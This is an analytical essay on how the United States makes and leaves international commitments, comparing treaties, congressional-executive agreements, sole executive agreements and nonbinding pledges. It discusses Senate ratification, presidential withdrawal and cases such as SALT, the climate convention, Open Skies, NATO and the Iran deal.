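Hathaway attributes the division mainly to historical accident and politics. Human rights agreements, for example, go to the Senate partly because of a fight in the 1950s over the Bricker Amendment, a group of proposed constitutional changes. Its supporters wanted to keep the United States out of human rights agreements that opponents of segregation might use. The amendment failed, but the compromise that ended the fight left human rights to the treaty process. State Department guidelines help preserve such habits by directing officials to consider past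 practice when choosing an agreement's form.

Extradition and taxation together make up 47 percent of the treaties, but they hardly seem like the most valuable promises the United States made in those two decades. Defense agreements fit Martin's prediction equally poorly, since Hathaway counted no treaties among them, although many may have been routine. Agreements among several countries support the prediction somewhat better, if they tend to be worth more than agreements between two. They made up 35 percent of the treaties but only 6 percent of the executive agreements. Even so, Hathaway counted more of them as executive agreements (152) than as treaties (130), a narrow majority that she describes elsewhere in the article as vast.

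Habit weakens the signal but does not necessarily eliminate it. If every extradition agreement goes to the Senate, a partner learns nothing from the president's choice of form, but it may still learn something from the president's decision to pursue the agreement, which is the decision in Martin's formal model. The choice of form should be most informative for subjects such as investment and fisheries, where presidents use both treaties and executive agreements. A test limited to those subjects would be a better guide to whether the choice sends a signal than one that also includes mail and extradition.

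### The ratification premium

One president may have to concede far more than another for a similar agreement. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz studied this in nuclear arms control in *The Ratification Premium* (2018). People often say that only a hawk such as Richard Nixon could have opened relations with China. The three scholars argue that a dove could have done it too, but would have had to concede more.

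In their model, the president knows whether the adversary will honor a treaty, but senators do not. A hawk wants to cut weapons only if the adversary will too, so a hawk's support for a treaty is evidence that the cuts are safe. A strong dove might want to reduce military spending anyway, and would sign even if the adversary planned to cheat. Senators therefore look for reassurance from a colleague who knows the subject and is hard to persuade.

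That colleague can ask for something in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. The endorsement is still informative when everyone knows the president made concessions to get it, because an informed hawk would demand much more to support a dangerous treaty than a safe one. Other senators can therefore judge the treaty partly by the size of the concessions. Kreps and colleagues call the extra amount that a dove concedes the ratification premium.

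Nixon gave up very little to secure approval of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) agreements with the Soviet Union. In 1972 the Senate approved both the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the accompanying Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, each by 88 votes to 2. To win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the administration agreed to invest in a new submarine and bomber. But Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later wrote that these were things the administration was "determined to do anyway."

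Jimmy Carter had a harder time with SALT II, which he signed in June 1979. Carter had canceled the B-1 bomber and talked of eliminating nuclear weapons, and many senators thought him soft on defense. After failing to win over two prominent senators, Henry Jackson and Howard Baker, the administration turned to Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whose views on military matters influenced his colleagues. Carter had requested a 3 percent annual increase in defense spending after inflation, but Nunn and two other senators asked for at least 4 to 5 percent. On December 12, Carter announced an increase of about 4 percent. Later that month Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and the administration withdrew the treaty from consideration.

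Two later treaties followed a similar pattern. The Senate unanimously approved George W. Bush's 2002 arms treaty with Russia, but Barack Obama won approval for the New START treaty in 2010 only after agreeing to a major modernization of the American nuclear arsenal.

These cases are hard to reconcile with the later argument that giving up more to win ratification sends a stronger signal. If so, Moscow should have learned more about Carter's commitment from his struggle than about Nixon's from the easy passage of SALT I. Nixon gave up almost nothing that he valued, so his side payments were weak evidence of his resolve. Yet the 88–2 vote was a good sign that Congress would support the agreement in practice, which is what a partner should care about according to Martin's book.

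The premium is also an odd way to send a message to an adversary, because Carter was offering to buy more weapons to win approval for a treaty that limited them. Kreps and colleagues note that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia seems to have objected to these spending increases. But the increases were meant for skeptical American senators. In the model, they serve mainly to show those senators that the other side can be trusted, and anything Moscow learned from them about American intentions was incidental.

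### Hostile senators and departing presidents

A foreign government that sees a president give up a lot to get a treaty ratified has to work out why that was necessary. The president may be unusually committed, or the opposition party may want to deny the president a victory. Kreps and colleagues find that partisanship and sincere hawkishness have the same effects in their model, so even an observer who follows the Senate closely may not be able to tell them apart. They also expect that growing polarization will force Democratic presidents to give up more for ratification and push them toward executive agreements.

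The numerical example shows how this could mislead a partner. Suppose a treaty costs a reliable president 5.5 to ratify, and the president submits it. The other party then gains seats in an election, which raises the cost of the next treaty to 7. The same president, who values cooperation at 6, doesn't submit that one. A partner that takes the missing treaty as a sign of bad faith will be wrong. If a friendly Senate instead lowers the cost to 2, an unreliable president can also find a treaty worthwhile, and ratification is much weaker evidence of reliability.

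Ratification is still some evidence of the president's intentions, because a president who pushes a treaty through a hostile Senate gives up something that an indifferent president would have kept. The partner has to compare that sacrifice with what the president stood to gain by cheating, and it usually knows neither very well. The signal is therefore most useful when the partner can follow American politics well and seriously doubts the president. It is least useful when the partner already trusts the president or cannot follow what the Senate is doing.

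A deeper problem is that ratification signals only the reliability of the president who sought it. If a reliable president gives up 5.5 to win ratification and then leaves office, the successor may value cooperation at only 2. The successor did not give up the 5.5 and could not recover it by keeping the agreement. With the penalty for reneging still at 5, the successor would net 5 by breaking the promise and 2 by keeping it, the same as if there had been no Senate campaign. A penalty of 9 would hold the successor to the agreement, whoever had negotiated it.

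Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, finds that American treaties outlast executive agreements, and suggests that presidents who choose the treaty form are signaling greater commitment. But a president's commitment can explain why an agreement survives under later presidents only if they share it, perhaps because presidents use treaties for promises that both political parties support. Otherwise, a successor needs a separate reason to stay in the agreement. Carter inherited a nearly complete SALT II agreement from the Nixon and Ford administrations. Since no treaty yet bound him, he was able to set it aside and seek deeper cuts, despite his predecessors' years of work.

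## Ratification as a restraint on leaving

Two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, but presidents now decide whether to leave one, so the Senate's vote does much less to keep the United States in a treaty than one might expect from the two-thirds rule. In the nineteenth century, presidents generally needed the Senate's permission to leave. Such a requirement could let a foreign government worry less about the next American election, because a new president could not leave a ratified treaty as easily as Carter set aside the unfinished SALT II agreement.

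### A power the Constitution does not assign

Article II of the Constitution sets out how the United States makes treaties but not how it leaves them. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) traces how Congress and presidents have handled withdrawal. In 1798, Congress passed and John Adams signed a law ending four treaties with France. Congress has never again tried to end a treaty without relying on the president to notify the other side. In the nineteenth century, it more often authorized or instructed the president to give notice, and presidents regularly complied. After Congress called for an end to the Oregon Territory treaty with Britain, Secretary of State James Buchanan wrote to the American ambassador that the president and the ambassador both had a "duty to conform."

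William McKinley's administration broke with this practice in 1899 by ending parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland without asking Congress. As late as 1909, an executive branch memorandum still described joint action with Congress as the more "effective and unquestionable" method. Unilateral exits became more common under Franklin Roosevelt and then became the norm. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Book on Historical Gloss and Foreign Affairs, Part III*, law professor Curtis Bradley says this was probably because the country was playing a larger role in the world and making more treaties, and because more treaties had clauses letting a party leave after giving notice.

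Lawyers on both sides argue by analogy. Supporters of presidential power compare leaving a treaty to dismissing a senior official, which the president can usually do alone even if the Senate had to confirm the appointment. Supporters of Congress compare it to repealing a statute, which a president cannot do alone, and point out that the Constitution makes both treaties and statutes the "supreme Law of the Land." Their opponents answer that Congress can enact a statute over a president's veto but cannot make a president ratify a treaty.

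The comparison with officials does not fit the purpose of a commitment well. A president needs to be able to dismiss subordinates who have lost the president's confidence, but a treaty partner wants a promise that will last even if a president loses interest in it.

### What the courts left open

In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court declined to decide whether a president can end a treaty alone. President Carter had ended a 1954 defense treaty with Taiwan as part of recognizing the government in Beijing, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other lawmakers sued. An appeals court upheld Carter's action, but the Supreme Court threw out that ruling. As Galbraith (2020) explains in *Rejoining Treaties*, four justices considered the case a political question, meaning one for the elected branches to resolve, while Justice Lewis Powell thought it was premature.

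In *Kucinich v. Bush* (2002), Representative Dennis Kucinich challenged George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A federal district court dismissed the case because it raised a political question and because Kucinich lacked standing, which requires a plaintiff to show a personal injury that a court could remedy.

Lawyers have no ruling to follow, so they rely mainly on practice. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarized that practice in section 313 of its *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law* (2018). Under that section, the president may withdraw the country from a treaty if international law allows it. Sue Biniaz, a former American climate negotiator, and Galbraith call this the mainstream view in Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*. They add that it applies only if neither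 the Senate's resolution of consent nor a statute has limited withdrawal.

Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, disagrees. *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel 2026) quotes his view that the president has "no general unilateral power" to leave international agreements. Koh proposes a "mirror principle": leaving an agreement should require legislative approval comparable to that needed to join it. To leave a Senate-approved treaty, the president would need the approval of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate. By the same logic, a president could withdraw unilaterally from an agreement that a president had made unilaterally. Koh adds that *Goldwater* and *Kucinich* give presidents no solid legal basis for withdrawal, because the judges did not decide whether a president may withdraw unilaterally.

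Koh's principle would make the Senate's vote a much stronger assurance to foreigners. But no court has adopted it, and Galbraith thinks it faces "an uphill argument in light of past practice."

### Fifty-seven supporters and no vote

The two-thirds rule gives a treaty some protection if senators later become less willing to make concessions. In the earlier example, each of a hundred senators accepts concessions up to his or her own number, so a deal at 34 wins 67 votes and a deal at 50 wins 51. If every senator's limit falls by 10 after ratification, the deal at 34 still has the support of 57 senators (44 to 100), but the deal at 50 has only 41 (60 to 100). The stricter rule leaves this margin because it excludes terms that only a bare majority would have accepted.

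Now suppose that a new president wants to leave, and that every senator who no longer supports the deal would vote to leave it.

| Who must approve the exit | Deal at 34 (57 senators for, 43 against) | Deal at 50 (41 for, 59 against) |
|---|---|---|
| President alone | The country can leave | The country can leave |
| President and a majority of senators | The country stays | The country can leave |
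| President and two-thirds of senators | The country stays | The country stays |

If the president alone decides whether to leave, a deal with 57 supporters in the Senate is no safer than one with 41. The extra support matters only if a majority of senators must approve an exit. Koh's principle would work much like that rule, since Congress could authorize an exit by ordinary law, although the House would have to agree too. If two-thirds of senators had to approve an exit, both deals would survive, even though 59 senators wanted to leave one of them. Foreign partners would find such a promise very reliable, but the United States might hesitate to make it.

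The 57 senators could not easily block withdrawal once the president had decided to leave. The president could veto a bill forbidding it, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both houses. The treaty's supporters would be 10 votes short in the Senate alone. They could still put pressure on the president by holding up nominations or funding for other projects, for instance, but a president who cared enough about leaving could put up with that.

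### The climate convention

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change is a hard test of whether Senate approval restrains a later president. The Senate approved it without opposition in 1992, and George H.W. Bush ratified it. In the numerical example, it would be a deal at 1, which all hundred senators accept. The convention drew no opposition partly because it required little. The United States had insisted that the aim of returning emissions to 1990 levels not be legally binding.

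On January 7, 2026, Donald Trump ordered the government to withdraw from 66 international organizations and put the convention on the list. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), cites the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws" and does not mention the Senate's vote. For United Nations bodies, Trump defined withdrawal as "ceasing participation in or funding to those entities" as far as the law allowed. Biniaz and Galbraith pointed out that this was not quite an order to formally leave the treaty.

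The United States gave formal notice of withdrawal seven weeks later, on February 27, 2026, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026). Article 25 of the convention sets a one-year waiting period, so the United States remains a party until February 27, 2027. It will then be the only country to have left, according to Scientific American's *Why Trump’s Abrupt Exit from Pivotal Climate Treaty Matters*.

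The administration had stopped taking part well before it gave notice of withdrawal. It sent no delegation to the 2025 climate talks in Brazil and did not submit a mandatory report on American emissions that year. Biniaz and Galbraith suggest that the country's behavior as a nonmember may be hard to distinguish from its behavior in 2025. Even a rule requiring the Senate's consent to withdrawal would not have produced the missing report. It would have kept the United States legally bound, which has some value to a later president but much less to partners who want action now.

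Environmental groups objected that Trump could not withdraw from a Senate-approved treaty on his own. Jean Su of the Center for Biological Diversity argued that the country had to leave by the same process it had used to join. Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate* reported that the group was considering going to court. No one appears to have sued over the withdrawal.

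Any plaintiff would struggle to show standing. Koh told Schonhardt (2026), in *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty*, that climate change harms everybody, so one person can hardly claim an unusual injury. A state such as California could point to costly floods, but the convention contains no specific duty to cut emissions, so the damage would be hard to trace to the American exit. Members of Congress might argue that Trump had nullified a legislative vote. Bradley expected judges either to call the case a political question or to side with Trump.

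### Returning on an old vote

A later president might be able to rejoin the convention without asking the Senate again. Galbraith argues that the 1992 resolution of consent is still in effect. Nothing in it limits American membership to one unbroken period, and presidents sometimes ratify treaties years after the Senate has approved them. There is also a partial precedent in UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency. Ronald Reagan took the United States out, and George W. Bush rejoined in 2003, apparently relying on the statute that had authorized the original entry.

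Her strongest argument is about the balance between the branches. Presidents have discretion over whether to ratify a treaty, so it is reasonable for them to have discretion over leaving it. But it would be odd if a president could also erase a Senate resolution and so bind every successor. Galbraith allows exceptions where the original resolution rules out rejoining, two-thirds of the Senate has since changed it, or Congress has passed a law to the contrary.

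The Competitive Enterprise Institute disagrees. Its *Trump withdraws from UN Framework Convention; ends illusion we’ll always have Paris* welcomes the exit partly because the institute believes that a future president would need a new Senate vote to rejoin. If the institute is right, a president could leave a treaty without the Senate's consent, but the two-thirds rule would let 34 senators block the country's return.

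If Galbraith is right, each president could choose whether to rejoin on the basis of the 1992 vote, and membership would begin 90 days after the president deposited a new document with the United Nations. An American return would be more likely, but foreign governments would also have to deal with a country whose membership could change after each presidential election.

### What could hold a president to a treaty

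The Senate could write a limit on withdrawal into its resolution of consent before the president ratifies a treaty. Bradley thinks that such a condition, or a statute, should bind presidents because he regards withdrawal as a power that they share with Congress. The Senate considered a reservation to SALT II that would have required Senate approval for termination. The Justice Department prepared a memorandum on the proposal in November 1979, but the treaty never came to a vote. The Senate attached two conditions when it approved the Open Skies Treaty in 1993, but neither concerned withdrawal.

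The sharpest dispute over exit later concerned that treaty, which lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Any member may leave after giving at least six months' notice. In 2019, Congress passed a law requiring the administration to inform several committees 120 days before giving that notice. Trump signed the law but reserved the right to disregard the requirement where it conflicted with his "exclusive constitutional authorities".

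On May 22, 2020, the secretaries of state and defense told Congress that the United States was leaving the Open Skies Treaty and would not wait out the notice period set by law. They cited Russian violations, including limits on flights over Kaliningrad. In a letter quoted by the American Society of International Law, the chairmen of two House committees protested that withdrawing without notice was "in direct violation" of the law.

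The administration was acting on advice from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that interprets the law for the executive branch. The office's opinion, *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), argued that Congress could not even require a delay, because only the president may carry out treaties and conduct diplomacy. Earlier administrations had claimed they could withdraw from treaties when Congress had not restricted withdrawal, but according to the Congressional Research Service, this was apparently the first public claim that Congress could not restrict it at all. Courts need not accept the opinion, but executive branch lawyers have historically treated such opinions as binding.

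If the administration had waited 120 days, it could not have given notice until September 19, 2020, and the withdrawal would have taken effect in March 2021, after Joe Biden became president in January. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, so Biden could have kept the United States in the treaty. Instead, the withdrawal took effect on November 22, 2020. An analysis in Lawfare listed possible ways to return, including declaring Trump's notice invalid because he had ignored the statute. Biden never rejoined, and Russia left the treaty in December 2021.

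A notice period can therefore protect a treaty without giving legislators a veto, if an election comes before the period ends. It does little against a president who gives notice early in the term. The climate convention's one-year notice period will end almost two years before Trump's term does.

Congress went further in 2023 with a law about NATO, the military alliance between the United States, Canada and much of Europe. The law forbids the president to withdraw from the alliance's founding treaty without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service describes it as apparently the first statute to prohibit a president from unilaterally withdrawing from a treaty. Because the law requires approval in advance, supporters of the alliance would not have to override a veto to stop a withdrawal. In the numerical example, the law moves the treaty from the table's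 first row to roughly the second.

A court would probably be more willing to hear a case about NATO than one about Taiwan or the climate. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), the Supreme Court held that judges should decide whether a statute unconstitutionally interferes with the president's powers. Judges would then probably apply Justice Robert Jackson's framework from a 1952 case, in which a president has the most power when acting with Congress's authorization and the least when defying its express will. When Congress is silent, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" between the two, where Nevitt and Patel place most treaty withdrawals. A president who left NATO in defiance of the statute could win only by showing that the decision belongs to the president alone, as the Office of Legal Counsel maintains. A challenger would also have to establish standing, which may be the harder problem.

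*Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) notes that few scholars have considered what would happen if a president refused to comply with such a law. The question became less theoretical in April 2026, when Trump said he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO because it had not helped to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026), many people expected him to announce a withdrawal in a speech that night, but he did not. The statute may have discouraged him, but so may the opposition he would have faced even if the statute had not existed.

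*As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill* (Raufoglu, 2026) describes a further safeguard, proposed in a bill that members of both parties introduced on September 24. The bill would require a president to consult Congress within 72 hours of considering withdrawal, and any move to withdraw would lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved it. Even if perfectly enforced, such a law could only keep the United States in the alliance, not assure Poland or Estonia that an American president would fight for them.

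Laws that carry out a treaty at home can also restrain a president, because leaving the treaty does not repeal them. Only Congress can do that. Bradley points out that some statutes lapse automatically because Congress tied them to the agreement, as it has done with parts of American trade law. But suppose a treaty bans a weapon, and a separate statute that isn't tied to the treaty makes it a crime to build one. If the president leaves the treaty, the weapon remains illegal until Congress changes the law, and the 57 senators who still support the deal can refuse to change it. The partner no longer has a legal right to American restraint, but the United States may still go without the weapon if the president's officials enforce the statute.

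The statute has to be specific for this to work. Westrate notes in *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations* that a 1987 law directs the president to "work towards multilateral agreements" on greenhouse gases. This general instruction did not keep Trump in the climate convention, even though the Justice Department had invoked both the law and the convention in its challenge to state climate laws in Vermont and New York.

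### The price of leaving

A president who is free to leave a treaty may still hesitate if other countries would cooperate less afterwards. In Martin's model, this loss of cooperation would be part of *c*, the penalty for reneging, and would fall on a successor as well as on the president who made the promise. The political scientist Averell Schmidt argues that withdrawing from a treaty damages a country's relations with the remaining members. The damage is hard to measure because the country has often quarreled with them before leaving.

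Nevitt and Patel write that America has undermined its credibility by repeatedly leaving and rejoining climate agreements, though they do not measure the harm. At the November 2026 climate talks in Türkiye, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari acknowledged that trust among America's partners had been damaged, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Ansari wants the United States to rejoin the Paris Agreement, so she had a political reason to stress the damage.

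The consequences of leaving probably vary a good deal from one treaty to another. Bradley counts dozens of unilateral terminations since *Goldwater*, most of which caused little constitutional controversy. Using a withdrawal clause is also different from violating a treaty. Every member of the climate convention accepted article 25, so each had reason to know that another could leave with a year's notice.

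Other countries may be reluctant to penalize a country for leaving, even when they are angry. After Trump's order, the head of the climate convention's secretariat said "the doors remain open" for an American return. The remaining members have good reason to want the largest historical emitter of greenhouse gases back, but a country that expects an easy return has less to fear from leaving. In a treaty between two countries, the abandoned partner has more leverage because the treaty cannot resume without its consent. It can ask for better terms or refuse.

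## Statutes, executive agreements and nonbinding pledges

Most American promises to other countries never go to the Senate as treaties. The alternatives all avoid the two-thirds vote, but they differ in how much they reveal about the president's intentions and in how easily the next president can undo the promise.

### Approval and law in one vote

Hathaway wants the United States to replace nearly all its treaties with congressional-executive agreements, which both houses approve by ordinary law after negotiations end. She argues that these agreements are more reliable promises than treaties, even though they need fewer votes in the Senate.

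Her first reason is that congressional-executive agreements are easier to carry out. A treaty that is not self-executing needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and then a majority in each house to pass the law that puts it into effect. In 1992 the Senate consented to the Basel Convention on shipments of hazardous waste, but Congress never passed the necessary law, and the United States has not ratified the convention. A single act can approve a congressional-executive agreement and change American law to match it, so the partner doesn't have to worry about a second vote.

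Approval is also less uncertain when an agreement needs a simple majority in Congress rather than two-thirds of the Senate. By early 2008, the Senate had rejected 21 treaties, 12 of which had won a majority. Another 48 were awaiting Senate action, one of them since 1949. But an ordinary law must also pass the House, and a minority of senators can block most bills by filibuster unless 60 senators vote to end debate, so the difference between the two requirements is smaller than it looks.

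For trade agreements, Congress has sometimes ruled out the filibuster through "fast track", a promise to hold a yes-or-no vote on a finished deal within a fixed time. Congress does not always keep this promise. The United States and Colombia signed a trade agreement in 2006, but the House suspended the timetable for a vote in April 2008, and Congress did not approve the agreement until October 2011.

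Hathaway's second reason concerns withdrawal. A president may be able to end the international obligation by notifying the partner, but the statute stays in force until Congress repeals it, unless Congress made it depend on the agreement. The same is true of a separate law that carries out a treaty.

Yoo (2011), in *Rational Treaties*, partly agrees. He thinks a treaty is the stronger signal before approval, because the president has to work harder for the votes and officials have to defend the deal under oath. After approval, he thinks a congressional-executive agreement is the stronger commitment, because a president needs Congress's consent to leave it. This goes further than Hathaway, who accepts that a president could end the international obligation alone.

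Yoo uses this trade-off to explain why arms control agreements usually go to the Senate while trade agreements go to both houses. Rival militaries hide information from each other and may want to withdraw quickly if a new threat appears. Companies deciding whether to build a factory care more about whether tariffs will stay low for years.

Yoo uses population to measure the extra effort that a treaty requires. Senators from the 17 smallest states, who represented 7.4 percent of Americans in 2009, could block a treaty. Without a filibuster, blocking a bill could take senators from the 25 smallest states, with 16 percent of the population. But he also calculates that senators representing about 10 percent could sustain a filibuster. By his figures, a treaty loses most of its advantage as a signal when senators can filibuster a bill.

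### What a president can still undo

In *Exiting Congressional-Executive Agreements*, Bradley (2018) rejects the claim that these agreements are harder to leave than treaties. His main example is the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which let any member withdraw on six months' notice. Presidents had long used similar clauses to leave treaties on their own, and Bradley sees no persuasive reason to treat NAFTA differently. He does not regard a congressional-executive agreement as merely a statute, because Congress cannot make an international agreement without the president. In his view, a president who leaves one does not repeal the law that approved it, just as a president who leaves a treaty does not repeal the Senate's resolution of consent.

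If Bradley is right, Yoo's argument fails, but Hathaway can still argue that the statute outlives the agreement. Bradley accepts that it sometimes does, but statutes often lapse automatically in trade, the field where these agreements matter most. When he wrote, the United States had 14 free trade agreements covering 20 countries. For most of them, Congress had set the implementing law to lapse the day the agreement ended. Under the rule that governed NAFTA, lower tariffs would continue for a year after an American withdrawal, unless the president restored the old rates sooner.

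Congress has an understandable reason to include such clauses. Without them, the United States might have to keep its tariffs low for a partner that had left the agreement. A statute that restrains the president more tightly can also weaken the partner's incentive to comply.

For both treaties and congressional-executive agreements, whether American policy survives depends more on what the implementing law provides than on how Congress approved the agreement.

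| Form of the promise | What remains in American law if the president leaves |
|---|---|
| Self-executing treaty | Nothing |
| Treaty with a separate implementing law | The law, unless Congress tied it to the treaty |
| Congressional-executive agreement with a lapse clause | Nothing, sometimes after a delay |
| Congressional-executive agreement whose statute stands alone | The statute |
| Sole executive agreement or nonbinding pledge | Nothing, unless a separate statute requires the same policy |

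Yoo notes that a treaty with a separate implementing law combines the two-thirds vote with a statute that the president cannot repeal. For a partner worried about the next president, this may be the best form the United States can offer without restricting withdrawal. But it is the hardest to approve, as the Basel Convention shows.

### Permission in advance

Hathaway's argument covers only agreements that Congress approves after negotiation. She writes that an agreement authorized in advance "is not equivalent." In 1954, for example, Congress authorized presidents to make agreements to sell surplus farm products to friendly countries, but said little about what the agreements should contain. A president who used that authority did not need another vote.

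Advance permission from Congress almost eliminates the doubt about approval but does very little to show whether the president is sincere. In Martin's model, it is as if the president could join without effort, so the partner learns nothing from the signature. The statute may show what Congress wanted at the time, but it could be decades old.

The permission can also be very general. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) examined the legal authority that the State Department has cited for recent agreements and found that some of the statutes did not expressly authorize an agreement. For deals on farm trade with Israel and vehicle safety standards with Saudi Arabia, the department relied partly on the US Trade Representative's general authority to negotiate. Such a citation gives a foreign government little reason to think that Congress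 supports the deal.

These differences complicate Martin's finding that treaties send a stronger signal than executive agreements. Hathaway objects that Martin's study did not separate sole executive agreements from congressional-executive ones. A fairer test would also separate agreements that Congress approved after negotiation from those it authorized beforehand, since the president must win a new vote only for the first kind.

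### The Paris Agreement

A president can make a sole executive agreement quickly because it requires no legislative vote, but a successor can withdraw from it just as quickly. Yoo considers it a weaker signal than a treaty and no stronger as a commitment. The State Department has nevertheless based some important agreements, including a security agreement with Ukraine, on the president's constitutional powers alone.

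The Paris Agreement on climate change is close to this type, though not a pure example. Barack Obama joined it in 2016 without asking Congress, but his administration's defenders could point to the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved, and to existing environmental laws. American negotiators had helped make this possible by keeping national emissions targets nonbinding. In the final hours of the talks, they insisted on wording that developed countries "should", rather than "shall", adopt economy-wide targets. A binding target might have required the Senate's consent, so the wish to avoid a vote affected what the United States promised as well as how it made the promise.

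| President's decision | Date of decision | Date it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Obama joins | September 3, 2016 | November 4, 2016 |
| Trump leaves | June 1, 2017 | November 4, 2020 |
| Biden rejoins | January 20, 2021 | February 19, 2021 |
| Trump leaves again | January 20, 2025 | January 27, 2026 |

Trump's first exit from the Paris Agreement took more than three years because members could not give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years, and then had to wait another year. The United States left the day after the 2020 election and was out for 107 days. The three-year bar had expired by 2025, so the second exit took about a year. The exit clause kept the United States in the agreement for most of Trump's first term, even though neither house of Congress had voted to join.

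The clause did not make Trump pursue Obama's climate policies. Domestic statutes were harder for him to reverse. He ordered the second withdrawal on his first day back in office, but he needed Congress to cut the clean energy tax credits it had enacted in 2022. His party controlled both houses, and Congress cut the credits in July 2025, so the statute protected them for only about six months of his term.

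### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. The State Department told Congress that the deal was a set of political commitments, not a treaty or an executive agreement. Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee that it had become impossible to get a treaty through the Senate.

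Congress had given itself 60 days to review the deal, but opponents could stop the sanctions relief only by passing a law, almost certainly over Obama's veto. In September, 58 senators voted to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, two fewer than they needed. The other 42 were enough to protect the deal, which would have needed 67 votes as a treaty. This procedure made approval far more likely, but Iran could also see that most senators opposed the deal.

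In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that Obama's successor could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen." Trump left the nuclear deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran stayed within the deal's main limits for about another year, then began to exceed them in stages. In later talks, it asked for guarantees that the United States would not leave again.

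The American statutes imposing sanctions had remained in place. Obama had waived the sanctions, and the deal did not call on the United States to seek repeal of the statutes until 2023, so Trump could restore the sanctions by ending the waivers. In Tsebelis's terms, sanctions were the legal status quo, and the need for Congress's consent to change the law protected them rather than the deal. Iran was also at a disadvantage because it had to ship out most of its enriched uranium and dismantle equipment before the main sanctions relief began in January 2016.

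If the Iran deal had been a binding agreement that required notice, Trump would have had to wait before withdrawing or else breach international law. He probably would have left anyway, since he had campaigned against the deal and the United States has left binding agreements, including the Paris Agreement. A law repealing the sanctions would have been a more serious obstacle, because he would have needed other legal authority or a new act of Congress to restore them. But Obama did not have the votes to pass such a law.

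The two governments returned to a nonbinding form on June 17, 2026, when they signed the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department cited only the president's constitutional authority to represent the country in foreign affairs.

### More pledges, and more reports to Congress

The United States now commonly makes nonbinding deals with other countries. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, assembled two databases of more than 3,000 such deals, focusing on joint statements and formal agreements between American agencies and their foreign counterparts. They concluded that nonbinding deals increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements and include many of the most consequential American agreements of recent years. Yet the executive branch had not collected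 them in one place or systematically reported them to Congress.

Congress has mostly responded to the growth of executive agreements by demanding information. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the secretary of state to send Congress the text of each executive agreement within 60 days after it took effect. Amendments from 2022 now require monthly reports, including on agreements signed but not yet in force. The State Department must also explain the legal authority for each agreement and publish many of the texts.

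The amendments extended these duties to some nonbinding deals for the first time. A deal qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee requests it in writing. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to request the Trump administration's arrangements with El Salvador for detaining people removed from the United States. The department included the diplomatic notes in its report the following month.

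The amendments have large gaps. They exempt nonbinding deals made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. They require officials to put binding oral agreements in writing, but apparently not nonbinding oral ones. By September 2026, the State Department had published its legal explanations for October 2023 through July 2026. For every nonbinding deal, it used the same general statement, which cited only the president's constitutional authority. These deals included two memoranda on foreign disinformation, with Poland and Romania, and a multilateral understanding on the military use of artificial intelligence.

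Reporting gives legislators a chance to object early, which Martin considers valuable, particularly when a deal will need money or a new law. It may also stop a later administration from denying that a promise exists. But legislators do not vote on the report. The president gives up very little by filing it, and the next president can drop the pledge without anyone's approval.

### The Taiwan Relations Act

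A country can also make a promise by statute, without an international agreement. When Jimmy Carter ended the defense treaty with Taiwan, his administration proposed a bill mainly to preserve unofficial ties. Congress added security provisions and passed the Taiwan Relations Act in spring 1979. The House approved the final version by 339 to 50 and the Senate by 85 to 4.

The act has some firm provisions. Under it, American laws about foreign countries continue to apply to Taiwan, even though the United States does not recognize its government. It also commits the United States to make available the arms Taiwan needs for "a sufficient self-defense capability". But the president and Congress decide which arms Taiwan needs, and how many.

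The act is vaguer about war. It declares that any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by force would be "of grave concern to the United States". The president must tell Congress promptly about a threat to Taiwan, and the two branches then decide what to do. The act does not oblige the United States to fight. The treaty that Carter ended was not much firmer, since it committed each side to meet an attack "in accordance with its constitutional processes."

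In August 1982, Ronald Reagan's administration issued a joint communiqué with China, saying it intended to reduce arms sales to Taiwan gradually. The administration told Congress that the communiqué was a statement of policy and did not override the Taiwan Relations Act. Ten years later, George H.W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. China could reasonably regard this as a broken promise, but Bush could justify the sale under the act.

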